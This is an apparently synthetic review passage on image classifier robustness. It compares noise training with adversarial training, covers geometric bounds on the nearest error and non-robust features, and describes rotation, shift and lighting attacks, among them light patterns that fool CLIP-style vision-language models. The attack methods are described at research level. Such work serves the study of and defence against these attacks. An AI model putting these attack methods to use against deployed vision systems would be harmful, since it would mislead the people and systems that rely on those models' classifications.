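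The gain was much smaller on larger photographs. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 47.5% to 47.7% with the best l-infinity budget and to 48.4% with the best l2 budget. On CIFAR-10, the average clearly improved, but performance on fog and low contrast got worse. Kireev and colleagues picked each budget by its score on the test corruptions, which could have inflated the results, but a check with a separate set of corruptions led to the same choices.

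### Why do the studies disagree?

The budget explains much of the disagreement. Kireev and colleagues found that a large budget lowers clean accuracy, and that accuracy on corrupted images falls with it. Laugros and colleagues found no benefit from training with budgets that averaged about 7/255. Kireev and colleagues also found none at 8/255, although the two teams used different images.

The perturbation budget that works best for natural corruptions is a poor choice against attackers. Kireev and colleagues observe that a network trained with a tiny l2 budget handles corruptions about ten times that size, but its protection against attacks doesn't extend much beyond the training budget. A developer who chooses a budget of 1/255 to handle blurry photographs therefore shouldn't expect the network to withstand attacks at 8/255.

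The **choice of corruptions** matters too. Laugros and colleagues criticised ImageNet-C for including three kinds of noise and four of blur but no rotation, translation or obstruction. In their own scores, the standard network and the adversarially trained one tied on the list of ten corruptions. But if noise counted three times, blur four times, and contrast and brightness once each, as they do in ImageNet-C, the standard network would average 0.82 and the adversarially trained one 0.91, and adversarial training would appear to help.

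The third difference is **what the average measures**. Rusak and colleagues report plain accuracy, which includes any loss on clean images. In their attack test, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 labelled 60.5% of clean images correctly and the standard one 75.2%. Dividing each network's ImageNet-C accuracy by its clean accuracy gives roughly 0.48 for the adversarially trained network and 0.52 for the standard one, so most of the ten-point drop disappears by Laugros and colleagues' measure. The ratio isolates the effect of the corruption, while plain accuracy measures how many corrupted images, such as foggy photographs, are labelled correctly.

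Results for noise training also depend on what share of the training images are noisy. When Kireev and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every training image, accuracy on ImageNet-100's corrupted images was 46.7%, slightly lower than with standard training. Adding it to only half the images gave 55.2%. Networks trained only on noisy images became specialised to one strength of noise and did worse on weaker noise. Rusak and colleagues had also left half of each batch clean, which may be one reason they found a large benefit where earlier teams had found little or none.

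Hendrycks and Dietterich reported early on that a defence called adversarial logit pairing improved performance on corruptions. This is little evidence that robustness to attacks brings robustness to corruptions, because Rusak and colleagues note that later work found the defence did not make networks more robust to attacks.

### Is "independent" the right word?

Laugros and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are "independent attributes", and say they have proved it. Their experiments cover two related network designs and five classes of photograph, a narrow base for a general claim. Their data also support independence more strongly in one direction than in the other.

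Training on natural variation had almost no effect on attacks at the larger budgets tested. Rusak and colleagues and the PixMix team did find gains at smaller budgets, but no developer could rely on those gains for protection.

Adversarial training and robustness to natural variation are not independent. Adversarial training raised the noise score by 0.14 and lowered the contrast score by 0.12. The average did not change because large gains and losses offset each other, so the consequences differ for a camera with a noisy sensor and one that works in fog.

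Other researchers' accounts of the relation seem to conflict with this one and with each other. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that errors under attack and errors under random noise have a common cause, and that reducing one should go with reducing the other. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), which compared 55 ImageNet models, found a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness among models with the same architecture. Both can be right, because adversarial training does help with noise, as Ford and colleagues would predict, but training with a large perturbation budget can lower clean accuracy enough to outweigh the gain on a broad set of corruptions.

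The two kinds of training can also work together. Kireev and colleagues combined AugMix with a variant of adversarial training that perturbs the network's internal activations as well as its input. Accuracy rose from 88.6% to 89.6% on CIFAR-10-C and from 59.3% to 61.1% on ImageNet-100's corrupted images. Clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell by 1.3 points.

"Distinct but related" would describe the evidence better than "independent". Under either description, the practical advice from Laugros and colleagues still applies. Developers have to work on both kinds of robustness, and they need to test each one even if a model scores well on the other.

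## Why do attacks survive training on random variation?

Training on random changes lowers a network's average loss over those changes, while an attacker looks for the single change that raises the loss most. In an image with thousands of pixel values, the highest loss can be far above the average, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel out while those of an attacker's changes add up. A network can therefore label nearly every noisy copy of an image correctly and still mislabel a copy that is very close to the original. Researchers agree on much of this, but they disagree about whether errors in noise and errors under attack are the same problem, and about why networks react to such small changes.

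### The average and the maximum

Let δ be a change to an image *x* with correct label *y*, and let *J* be the loss of a network with weights θ. Training on random variation minimises

average over (x, y) of [ average over random δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Adversarial training minimises

average over (x, y) of [ maximum over allowed δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Both formulas average over the training images, but one averages the loss over the possible changes to each image and the other takes the maximum. This difference determines which errors training corrects. Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 under 999 of 1,000 possible changes, and 0.01 under the last one. The losses are about 0.01 and 4.6, so the average is 0.015 and the maximum is 4.6. Fixing the bad change would lower the average by less than 0.005, so training on the average hardly corrects it. Ilyas, Santurkar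 and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, conclude that minimising an average is not enough when there is an attacker, and that training must explicitly account for the attacker.

### Why sampling covers angles but not pixels

For some kinds of variation, the average loss and the maximum loss are close. A rotation, for example, varies only in its angle. There are only 61 whole-degree angles from −30 to 30, and a network that handles pictures tilted by 10 and 11 degrees will usually handle one tilted by 10.5. Random sampling therefore soon comes near every angle, including the worst one.

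Pixel values can vary in far more ways. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them. Even if an attacker must raise or lower each one by exactly eight steps, there are 2 to the power of 3,072 possible patterns, or about 10^925. A training run that passes 200 times over the dataset's 50,000 training images, with fresh noise each time, uses only 10 million noise patterns.

Attacks survive training on random noise because random patterns all have much the same small effect on the network, and almost none of them resembles the attacker's pattern. The number of possible patterns is not enough to explain this, since networks trained on noise also do well on new noise of the same kind.

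### Small changes that add up

A linear classifier, the simplest kind, shows why. It multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose it has 3,072 weights, each either +0.01 or −0.01, and labels the image "cat" when the score is above zero. Changing one pixel value by 8/255, or about 0.0314, changes the score by only 0.000314.

An attacker who knows the weights lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. All the changes then push the score the same way, and it falls by

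3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

If the signs are random, about half the changes push the score up and half push it down. What typically remains grows with the square root of the number of values:

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017.

That is 55 times less, although every pixel changes by the same amount. If a picture of a cat has a score of 0.5, the attack lowers it to −0.46, so the classifier gets it wrong. Random signs would have to produce a total nearly 29 times its typical size to push the score below zero, and the chance of that is below one in 10^179.

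The example also suggests why noise training stops helping so early. A picture with a score of 0.054 is already safe against 999 in 1,000 random sign patterns, so the training has little left to correct, even though the picture needs a score of 0.96 to be safe against the attacker.

Classifiers tolerate more random noise than adversarial perturbation, and the gap widens as images get larger. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that, for a linear classifier, the ratio between the two is proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, that square root is about 388.

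Some researchers have proposed training for a point between the average and the worst case. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), an image counts as an error only if more than a chosen share of the random perturbations around it fool the network. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents this as a compromise between average-case training, which is accurate but brittle, and adversarial training, which is robust but overly conservative. The compromise makes sense for sensor noise, where rare failures may be acceptable, but it is a poor fit for attackers, who search for those failures. The perturbations that fool the network on the cat picture are so rare that the picture would pass at any tolerance a tester could measure.

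### How far away is the nearest error?

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested in 2014 that neural networks, though nonlinear, behave almost linearly near any given image. Ford and colleagues used this idea to make a testable prediction of how close the nearest error should be to an image, given how often the network fails on images with random noise added.

They used Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ for each pixel value. For a linear classifier the decision boundary is flat, so only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single random number, also with standard deviation σ. If the boundary is at l2 distance *d*, a noisy copy is misclassified when this number exceeds *d*. Writing μ for the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, and Φ for the normal distribution function, which gives the chance that a standard normal number falls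 below a given value, this means μ = Φ(−d/σ), or

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

If the noise has σ = 0.1, which is about 25 brightness steps, and the error rate is 1%, then Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. The typical length of the noise is σ times the square root of the number of values, which is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image. A 1% error rate at that distance therefore implies an error more than 20 times closer to the original image. If images had only three values, the typical length would be 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error.

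Reducing the error rate moves the nearest error surprisingly little:

| Error rate in noise (σ = 0.1) | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.31 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.48 |

Cutting the error rate under noise from 1% to 0.1% would be an impressive result on a benchmark of natural corruptions, but it would move the nearest error only 0.08 farther away. To move it out to the usual l2 budget of 0.5, the error rate would have to fall to about 1 in 3.5 million.

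Real networks are far from that. Ford and colleagues trained and tested a network on noise of this strength. For about 40% of the test images, it still misclassified at least one in 1,000 noisy copies. By the formula, each of those images has an error within a distance of 0.31.

For a given error rate, the distance to the nearest error grows with σ, so a 1% error rate at σ = 0.4 would put the nearest error at 0.93. But it is hard to reach 1% error under strong noise. A CIFAR-10 network trained at σ = 0.15 labelled 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images, and at σ = 0.25 the test figure was 62.2%.

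### Do real networks fit the prediction?

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, some trained ordinarily, some trained on noise and one trained adversarially. For each test image, they found the noise strength at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to what the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors somewhat further away than predicted. Ford and colleagues conclude that explaining adversarial examples does not require assuming strangely shaped decision boundaries.

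For one photograph of a panda, the formula roughly predicted the distance to one wrong label, but another wrong label was much closer. Under noise with a typical length of about 31, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula puts the nearest "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an "indri" error at 0.024. The prediction for one wrong label can therefore greatly overstate how safe an image is.

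Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, started from the attack instead. They wanted to know how likely random testing is to reveal an error that an attacker can reach. If a flat boundary lies at distance ε and a tester samples random perturbations of length up to δ, they prove that the chance of crossing it is at most

½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2),

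where *n* is the number of pixel values. The chance shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. With 3,072 values and perturbations up to twice as long as the attack, it is below one in 10^191.

They then attacked networks that each separated two classes, and tried 2,000 random perturbations on every test image that the attack had beaten. The table shows the share of those images for which at least one random perturbation also worked:

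| Greatest length of random perturbation | CIFAR-10 | Fashion MNIST (clothing) | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × the attack | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% |
| 5 × the attack | 2.57% | 13.35% | 5.1% |
| 10 × the attack | 40.57% | 57.43% | 36.07% |

On ImageNet, whose images are much larger, random perturbations ten times as long as the adversarial ones caused a ResNet-50 to misclassify only 2.5% of the vulnerable images.

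The pattern matches the theory, but the CIFAR-10 figures are much higher than a flat boundary allows. When random perturbations are ten times as long as the attack's, the bound is about one in ten million per try, so 2,000 tries should almost never succeed. Either the boundaries curve towards the image or, just as plausibly, the simple attack missed shorter perturbations, which would make the random ones relatively longer than they seemed. The flat-boundary model helps explain why random testing fails but does not reliably predict how often.

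Sutton and colleagues studied how the margin, the gap between typical images and the boundary, affects whether random noise reveals errors. In a model where the two classes touch, it does so in any number of dimensions. Once even a small margin separates the classes, the chance of finding an error at random falls exponentially with dimension, although the weakness remains. When they trained CIFAR-10 networks with random noise, even large amounts did not make the networks much less susceptible to attack, and accuracy dropped considerably.

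### A limit for every classifier

The formula for *d* assumes a flat boundary. Ford and colleagues also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for boundaries of any shape. In the oldest version of the idea, a circle has the shortest perimeter of all shapes with a given area. In the Gaussian version, a set of errors that random noise hits with a given probability μ has the fewest noisy images near it when the boundary is flat and all the errors are on one side.

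Therefore, if a classifier's error rate μ in Gaussian noise is below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most −σ Φ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as before. Ford and colleagues attacked 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and found that the five networks they tested were already close to this limit. To move errors further from noisy images, a developer would therefore have to reduce the error rate in noise, as adversarial training did.

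The theorem does not show that reducing errors in noise makes a network robust to attacks. Fewer errors raise the limit, but the network may not reach it. Also, the theorem is about images that are already noisy, while an attacker usually starts from a clean one.

A similar limit might make attacks on clean images unavoidable. In some spaces, any set of reasonable size lies close to almost every point, a property called concentration of measure. If natural images were distributed this way, a classifier that got even 1% of them wrong would have an error near almost every image, and no training method could prevent attacks. Earlier proofs showed this for idealised data, such as points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere.

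*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether concentration holds for real datasets. The researchers looked for a set of hypothetical errors that an attacker could reach from as few images as possible. They drew boxes around dense clusters of images and treated everything outside the boxes as an error. On CIFAR-10, they found a set that contained 14.2% of the test images and lay within 8/255 of 29.2% of them. An adversarially trained network with a similar error rate on clean images, 12.7%, got 53.0% wrong under attack. Concentration therefore cannot account for about 24 percentage points of the network's errors. On MNIST, with a maximum distance of 0.3, the gap was much smaller, with 8.3% for the set and 10.7% for the network.

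Their result shows that such a set of errors exists, but training a network to have only those errors may be hard or impossible. Later progress supports their optimism. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison misclassifies 6.4% of clean images and 24.7% under attack. The second figure is below the 29.2% that Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated for a less accurate classifier. They estimated 18.1% for a classifier with a clean error rate of 5.9%, so there may still be room to improve.

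### What does noise training change?

Ford and colleagues found that noise training and adversarial training each made networks more robust to both random noise and attacks. Noise training produced the larger increase in the amount of noise a network could tolerate, while adversarial training moved the nearest error farther from the input. They describe the effect of noise training on robustness to attacks as moderate.

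Both methods also made some natural changes much harder to handle. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10-C, with fog and contrast at their most severe:

| | Standard training | Noise training (σ up to 0.1) | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All corruptions, average | 76.3% | 81.2% | 80.9% |
| Severe fog | 76.6% | 38.0% | 44.2% |
| Severe loss of contrast | 85.7% | 19.4% | 55.3% |

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) offered an explanation in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns vary slowly across the picture, like a gradual change from light to dark, and high-frequency patterns vary from one pixel to the next. Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies. Gaussian noise affects all frequencies equally, so it swamps the faint high ones, and a network trained on it learns to rely on the low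 ones. Fog and low contrast change mainly the low frequencies, which that network now depends on.

Several tests supported this. When Yin and colleagues added noise only at the lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained and adversarially trained ones. When the noise was at high frequencies, those two did far better. Filtering high frequencies out of a network's input produced the same trade-off, improving results on noise and blur but worsening them on fog and contrast.

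Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, but its accuracy on foggy images got worse at every severity level, falling from 74.3% to 46.3% at the most severe. Matching the average strength of a natural change at each frequency is evidently not enough to prepare a network for that change, let alone for an attack. Yin and colleagues suspect that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily but needs the low ones, which contain most of the picture's content.

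A defender also cannot stop attacks by filtering out high frequencies, because an attacker can use other frequencies instead. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations against a standard network were spread across all frequencies, while those against an adversarially trained network were mostly low-frequency.

### One phenomenon or two?

Ford and colleagues conclude that researchers on attacks and on corruptions are "attacking essentially the same problem in two different ways". This is a serious alternative to the view of Laugros and colleagues that the two kinds of robustness are independent. Ford and colleagues' conclusion rests on a formula that fits real networks fairly well and a theorem that holds for all of them. It also led them to test several ImageNet defences that had been broken since publication, including JPEG compression and random resizing, on Gaussian noise. None of the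 defences made the network better at handling the noise. The inventors would have had reason to doubt their results if they had run this easy check.

The shared explanation is only about Gaussian noise, though, and Ford and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship with other corruptions, such as fog and low contrast, is more complicated. They also found an exception for noise, an adversarially trained MNIST network that did worse than a standard one. This network resists small changes by turning grey pixels black or white. It labelled 78.2% of images correctly in Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9% for the standard network. Under "pepper" noise, which blackens random pixels, it labelled 27.5% correctly, compared with 81.4%.

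The size of the effect explains much of the apparent conflict. If the distance to the nearest error grows only from 0.23 to 0.31 when noise errors fall tenfold, a network can become far better at handling noise and show no gain at an ordinary attack budget, which is close to what Laugros and colleagues measured. Their result is consistent with a common cause, because the formula of Ford and colleagues predicts hardly any protection until errors in noise have almost vanished.

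The two views lead to different predictions about what would happen if training removed the last errors in strong noise. If the problems were fully independent, attacks would remain as effective as before. On Ford and colleagues' account, small l2 attacks would largely disappear. The evidence here supports Ford and colleagues. Training on noise gives some protection against very small attacks, and randomised smoothing, a defence that takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image, uses the same link between errors in noise and small attacks. No comparable theorem exists for rotation, fog or contrast, and for these the problems are closer to independent.

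### Cues that people cannot see

Geometry explains why random noise misses errors that an attacker finds, but not why a network gives weight to thousands of faint signals. Ilyas and colleagues criticize Ford and colleagues' account for this gap. They propose that the signals are patterns in photographs that do help to predict the label, and that a network trained only for accuracy uses any pattern that helps, whether or not people can see it.

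They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. If each image *x* has a label *y* of +1 or −1, a feature is useful when *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive on average, so it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation for each image. A non-robust feature is useful on clean images, but an attacker can reverse it with a small change.

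To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set from altered CIFAR-10 images. For each image, they chose another class at random, perturbed the image with an l2 budget of 0.5 until a standard network assigned it to that class, and gave it the new label. A picture of a dog might look unchanged but carry the label "cat", so the labels look wrong to a person.

A new network trained only on these images labelled 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. A harder version relabelled every class as a fixed other class, so relying on the visible content of the images would consistently give the wrong answer. The network still reached 43.7%. It could only have learned this from the perturbations, so they must contain patterns that also occur in real images of the target class.

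Yin and colleagues found further signs that patterns people can't see can help networks classify images. They removed everything except high frequencies from ImageNet photographs, leaving images in which people can see almost nothing. Networks trained and tested on these images were still more than 50% accurate.

This account also explains why attacks transfer between models. Two networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn the same faint patterns, so a perturbation that exploits those patterns can fool both.

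Ilyas and colleagues then tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. They rebuilt each training image to keep only what an adversarially trained network responds to, then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. Under attacks with an l2 budget of 0.5, the new network was 21.9% accurate, compared with 0% for the standard network and 70.9% for the adversarially trained one. The data therefore accounts for some of the vulnerability, but cleaning it protected the network much less than adversarial training did.

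Later researchers accepted parts of this account and contested others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful the non-robust features are. It argues that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions how alien the features are, suggesting that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

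Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the main experiments and got similar results, with 62.0% and 33.4% accuracy from the two mislabelled training sets. The cleaned images did worse under a stronger test at the standard budget of 8/255. A network trained on them was 2.0% accurate, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. Crawford and colleagues found that the network trained on cleaned images had gone back to using non-robust features, apparently because the robust ones are built from them.

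They also separated attacks that exploit features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of a single network. To tell them apart, they trained four more networks of the same design from different random starting weights. A perturbation that also changes the output of those networks has probably altered a feature of the data, while one that affects only the network under attack is a bug. At a budget of 1/255, about 64% of successful attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network hardly affected the others. At 8/255, the figure was 0.2%, so nearly all attacks of the usual size exploited features.

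Crawford and colleagues trained their network with random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. They attacked it with a budget of 16/255, then applied the same random changes to the attacked images. Ordinary attacks kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Of the attacks constructed to be bugs, only 3.9% kept the wrong label and 85.7% returned to the correct one. Augmentation makes a network more likely to rely on patterns that survive flipping, cropping and rotation, and an attack made from those patterns survives these changes too.

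## What if the attacker chooses the rotation or the lighting?

Rotation and lighting stop being natural variation when someone chooses them to fool the model. An attacker can search for an angle or a light that makes a classifier fail, and such searches often succeed. Training on random rotations helps against these attacks, often far more than against pixel attacks, but an attacker can still find many errors.

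The kind of change and the way it arises are separate matters:

| | Chance decides | An attacker decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Rotation or lighting** | A phone held at a slant tilts a photo by 12 degrees | Someone tries many angles and submits one that the classifier gets wrong |
| **Pixel values** | A cheap sensor adds grain in dim light | Projected gradient descent computes a pattern within 8/255 |

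Laugros and colleagues trained on changes from the left column and tested against attacks from the bottom right cell, so their results don't cover the top right cell. Changes in the left column also remain a problem. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large image models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of ordinary edits, such as brightness changes and JPEG compression, and found them generally not robust.

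### Random and worst-case rotations

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width and height. They compared one random choice of rotation and shift with a grid search over all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. In the grid search, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every combination.

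| Dataset and training | Unaltered | Random change | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, random rotations and shifts | 99.5% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| MNIST, worst-of-10 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, random rotations and shifts | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
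| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, random rotations and shifts | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet, worst-of-10 | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

On CIFAR-10, random augmentation raised worst-case accuracy by 56 percentage points. Augmentation helps far less against pixel attacks, largely because random sampling covers angles and shifts much better than it covers pixel patterns.

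Augmentation still doesn't cover every case. The augmented CIFAR-10 network was right on 90.9% of randomly changed images, but an attacker with 775 tries could fool it on 41%. Engstrom and colleagues found that the angles that fool a network on a given image are scattered among safe ones, so a network can classify a picture correctly at most angles and still fail at a few.

On ImageNet, random augmentation raised worst-case accuracy by only 1.5 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by ten points. Worst-of-10 training, which uses the hardest of ten random changes to each image, raised worst-case accuracy by 21 points without lowering accuracy on unaltered images.

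Rotating an image can push part of the object out of the frame, which might explain some of the errors. To test this, the team added a black border so that nothing was lost, and trained new networks on the bordered images. Worst-case accuracy was still only 6.6% for the standard CIFAR-10 network and 15.4% for the ImageNet one.

Adversarial training on pixel changes did not make models robust to rotations and shifts. Worst-case accuracy was only 6.0% on CIFAR-10 with this training, and on MNIST it fell from 26.0% to 1.2%. Combining pixel attacks with rotations and shifts reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate effects.

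### Why ten guesses beat 200 gradient steps

The strongest pixel attacks use gradients, but gradients work poorly for choosing rotations. Against the standard CIFAR-10 network, 200 gradient steps over the angle and shift left accuracy at 62.7%, no better for the attacker than a single random guess. Taking the best of ten random guesses cut accuracy to 20.1%, and searching the full grid of angles and shifts cut it to 2.8%.

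An attacker who can adjust thousands of pixel values can nearly always reach a high loss by following the gradient, and different starting points lead to similar maxima. When the attacker instead chooses a rotation angle and a shift, Engstrom and colleagues found that the loss has many low local maxima where gradient ascent gets stuck. On MNIST, they also found large flat areas with no gradient to follow.

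Guessing works because rotations that fool the network are common. For a significant fraction of images, at least 20% of the options in the grid fooled it. If exactly 20% of the options work, the chance that ten independent guesses all miss is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Guessing pixel values would be hopeless. Guessing rotations also requires no knowledge of the weights, so a black-box attacker can do it.

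### How worst-of-k training works

A defender can use the same guesses in training. Each time an image comes up, worst-of-10 training follows these steps:

1. Draw ten random combinations of rotation and shift from the permitted range.
2. Run the network on all ten altered copies and calculate the loss on each.
3. Keep the copy with the highest loss and discard the other nine.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on that copy.

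Ordinary augmentation draws one copy of an image and trains on it, however easy it is, whereas worst-of-10 training draws ten and trains only on the hardest. If one rotation in ten fools the network, ordinary augmentation trains on such a rotation 10% of the time, and worst-of-10 training does so about 65% of the time.

The method makes training about six times slower, because the network has to process ten copies instead of one before each update. Searching the full grid for every image would make it hundreds of times slower. But if only 1% of the options make the network fail, ten guesses will find one of them only about 10% of the time. Rare failures can therefore remain after training, and a patient attacker can look for them.

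Engstrom and colleagues also had the network label several randomly rotated and shifted copies of each test image and take the most common answer. Combined with worst-of-10 training over a slightly wider range, this raised worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 81.5%. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) added a penalty that encourages a network to respond the same way to an image and its transformed copy. Such penalties removed about a fifth of the remaining worst-case errors on CIFAR-10 without extra computation.

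### Measures between the average and the worst case

The number of guesses gives a simple scale between chance and a determined attacker. The standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 60.9% after one guess, 20.1% after ten and 2.8% after the full grid. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, define a smoother scale. For each image, they calculate

( average over random δ of J(θ, x + δ, y)^q )^(1/q),

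where *q* is a number from 1 upwards. At *q* = 1 this is the ordinary average loss. Raising losses to a high power makes the largest ones dominate, so as *q* grows the result approaches the maximum.

In the earlier example, where the network fails under one change in 1,000, the measure rises from 0.015 at *q* = 1 to 2.3 at *q* = 10 and 4.3 at *q* = 100, close to the maximum of 4.6. Revealing a rarer bad change would take a higher *q*.

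Plain random sampling underestimates the measure at high *q*, because it seldom meets the changes that matter. Rice and colleagues instead move step by step through the possible changes, favouring high losses more and more strongly, and take the geometric mean of the losses they meet. For a standard CIFAR-10 network under pixel changes at *q* = 1,000, random sampling gave 1.2 and their method gave 5.0. These are their estimates for several networks, with a pixel budget of 0.03, slightly under 8/255, and with small rotations, flips, crops and changes of scale:

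| Change and training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Highest loss found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, standard | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| Pixels, random noise | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
| Pixels, adversarial | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |
| Spatial, standard | 0.44 | 2.45 | 4.64 | 4.89 | 5.63 |
| Spatial, random changes | 0.19 | 0.88 | 1.62 | 1.71 | 2.02 |

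Under pixel changes, the network trained on random noise is the best of the three at *q* = 1 and *q* = 10, but the adversarially trained network is far better at *q* = 100 and above. Which network is more robust therefore depends on how rare a failure must be before the user can ignore it.

The table also shows that bad pixel patterns are much rarer than bad rotations. For the standard network at *q* = 1,000, the spatial measure reaches 87% of the highest loss found, while the pixel measure reaches only 28%.

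It is hard to say which *q* an application needs. The tolerance in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* is easier to interpret, because it is the share of changes on which the model may fail. On the grid of 775 rotations and shifts, a 1% tolerance would allow up to seven failures per image. That may be acceptable for photos that people tilt by accident, but an attacker who can search the grid needs to find only one of those failures.

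### Attacks with light

Light can vary in more ways than an angle can, and gradients are useful again. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, built a differentiable renderer, a program that draws a picture of a three-dimensional scene and also calculates how each pixel would change if the light or an object's shape changed slightly. Multiplying those rates by the network's gradient for each pixel shows how to alter the light to raise the loss:

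change in loss per change in light = (change in loss per change in pixels) × (change in pixels per change in light).

They described the light with 147 numbers that allow only smooth variation, so the lighting looks plausible. An attack usually took fewer than ten steps. In one example, changing the light changed a network's top label from "t-shirt", at 86% confidence, to "miniskirt". When they restricted the light to a sky model with three settings, successful attacks still existed but were harder to find.

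The lighting attacks also worked on other networks and from other camera positions. Lighting designed to fool one network fooled four others between 43.5% and 81.2% of the time. Lighting computed from five views of an object succeeded on 64.2% of new views, while altered shapes succeeded on only 3.6%. This matters for driving because a car's camera captures a sign from many angles as the car approaches.

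Liu and colleagues then tested a defence on 500 real photographs of oranges under light patterns from a projector. A network trained on CIFAR-100 labelled 4.6% of them correctly. Adding 100 rendered images with random lighting to its training raised this to 40.4%, and adding 100 with adversarial lighting instead raised it to 65.8%. All three networks scored about 77% on ordinary test images. The results suggest that training on adversarial lighting helps with unusual lighting, but the test covered only one kind of object in a laboratory. The projected patterns were also not computed to fool the networks, so the test does not show that the networks could withstand an attacker.

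Recent models have the same weakness. Vision-language models such as CLIP match images with written descriptions, and can classify a photo by picking the label that fits best. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, relit whole scenes with several simulated lamps. They could not compute gradients through the relighting program, so they used an evolutionary search, which keeps the most damaging settings and varies them. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, added a small triangle of coloured light and compared its effect with earlier attacks on 300 photographs:

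| Lighting | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 98% | 98% | 93% |
| Natural light spots | 94% | 97% | 97% | 93% |
| Shadows | 84% | 82% | 95% | 79% |
| Relit scene (2025) | 46% | 64% | 84% | 51% |
| Coloured triangle (2026) | 29% | 23% | 36% | 11% |

Some of these models were barely affected by the older attacks, so testing only those attacks would have made the models look safe. The figures come from digitally edited images. They compare attacked images with the original photographs, not with images where the light was placed at random, so they don't separate the effect of the attacker's choice from the effect of a strange triangle in the picture.

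### Does protection against one kind of change weaken the other?

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) argue in *Can we have it all?* that there is a trade-off between handling rotations and resisting pixel attacks. Their rotations are random, so the trade-off is between the top left and bottom right cells of the first table.

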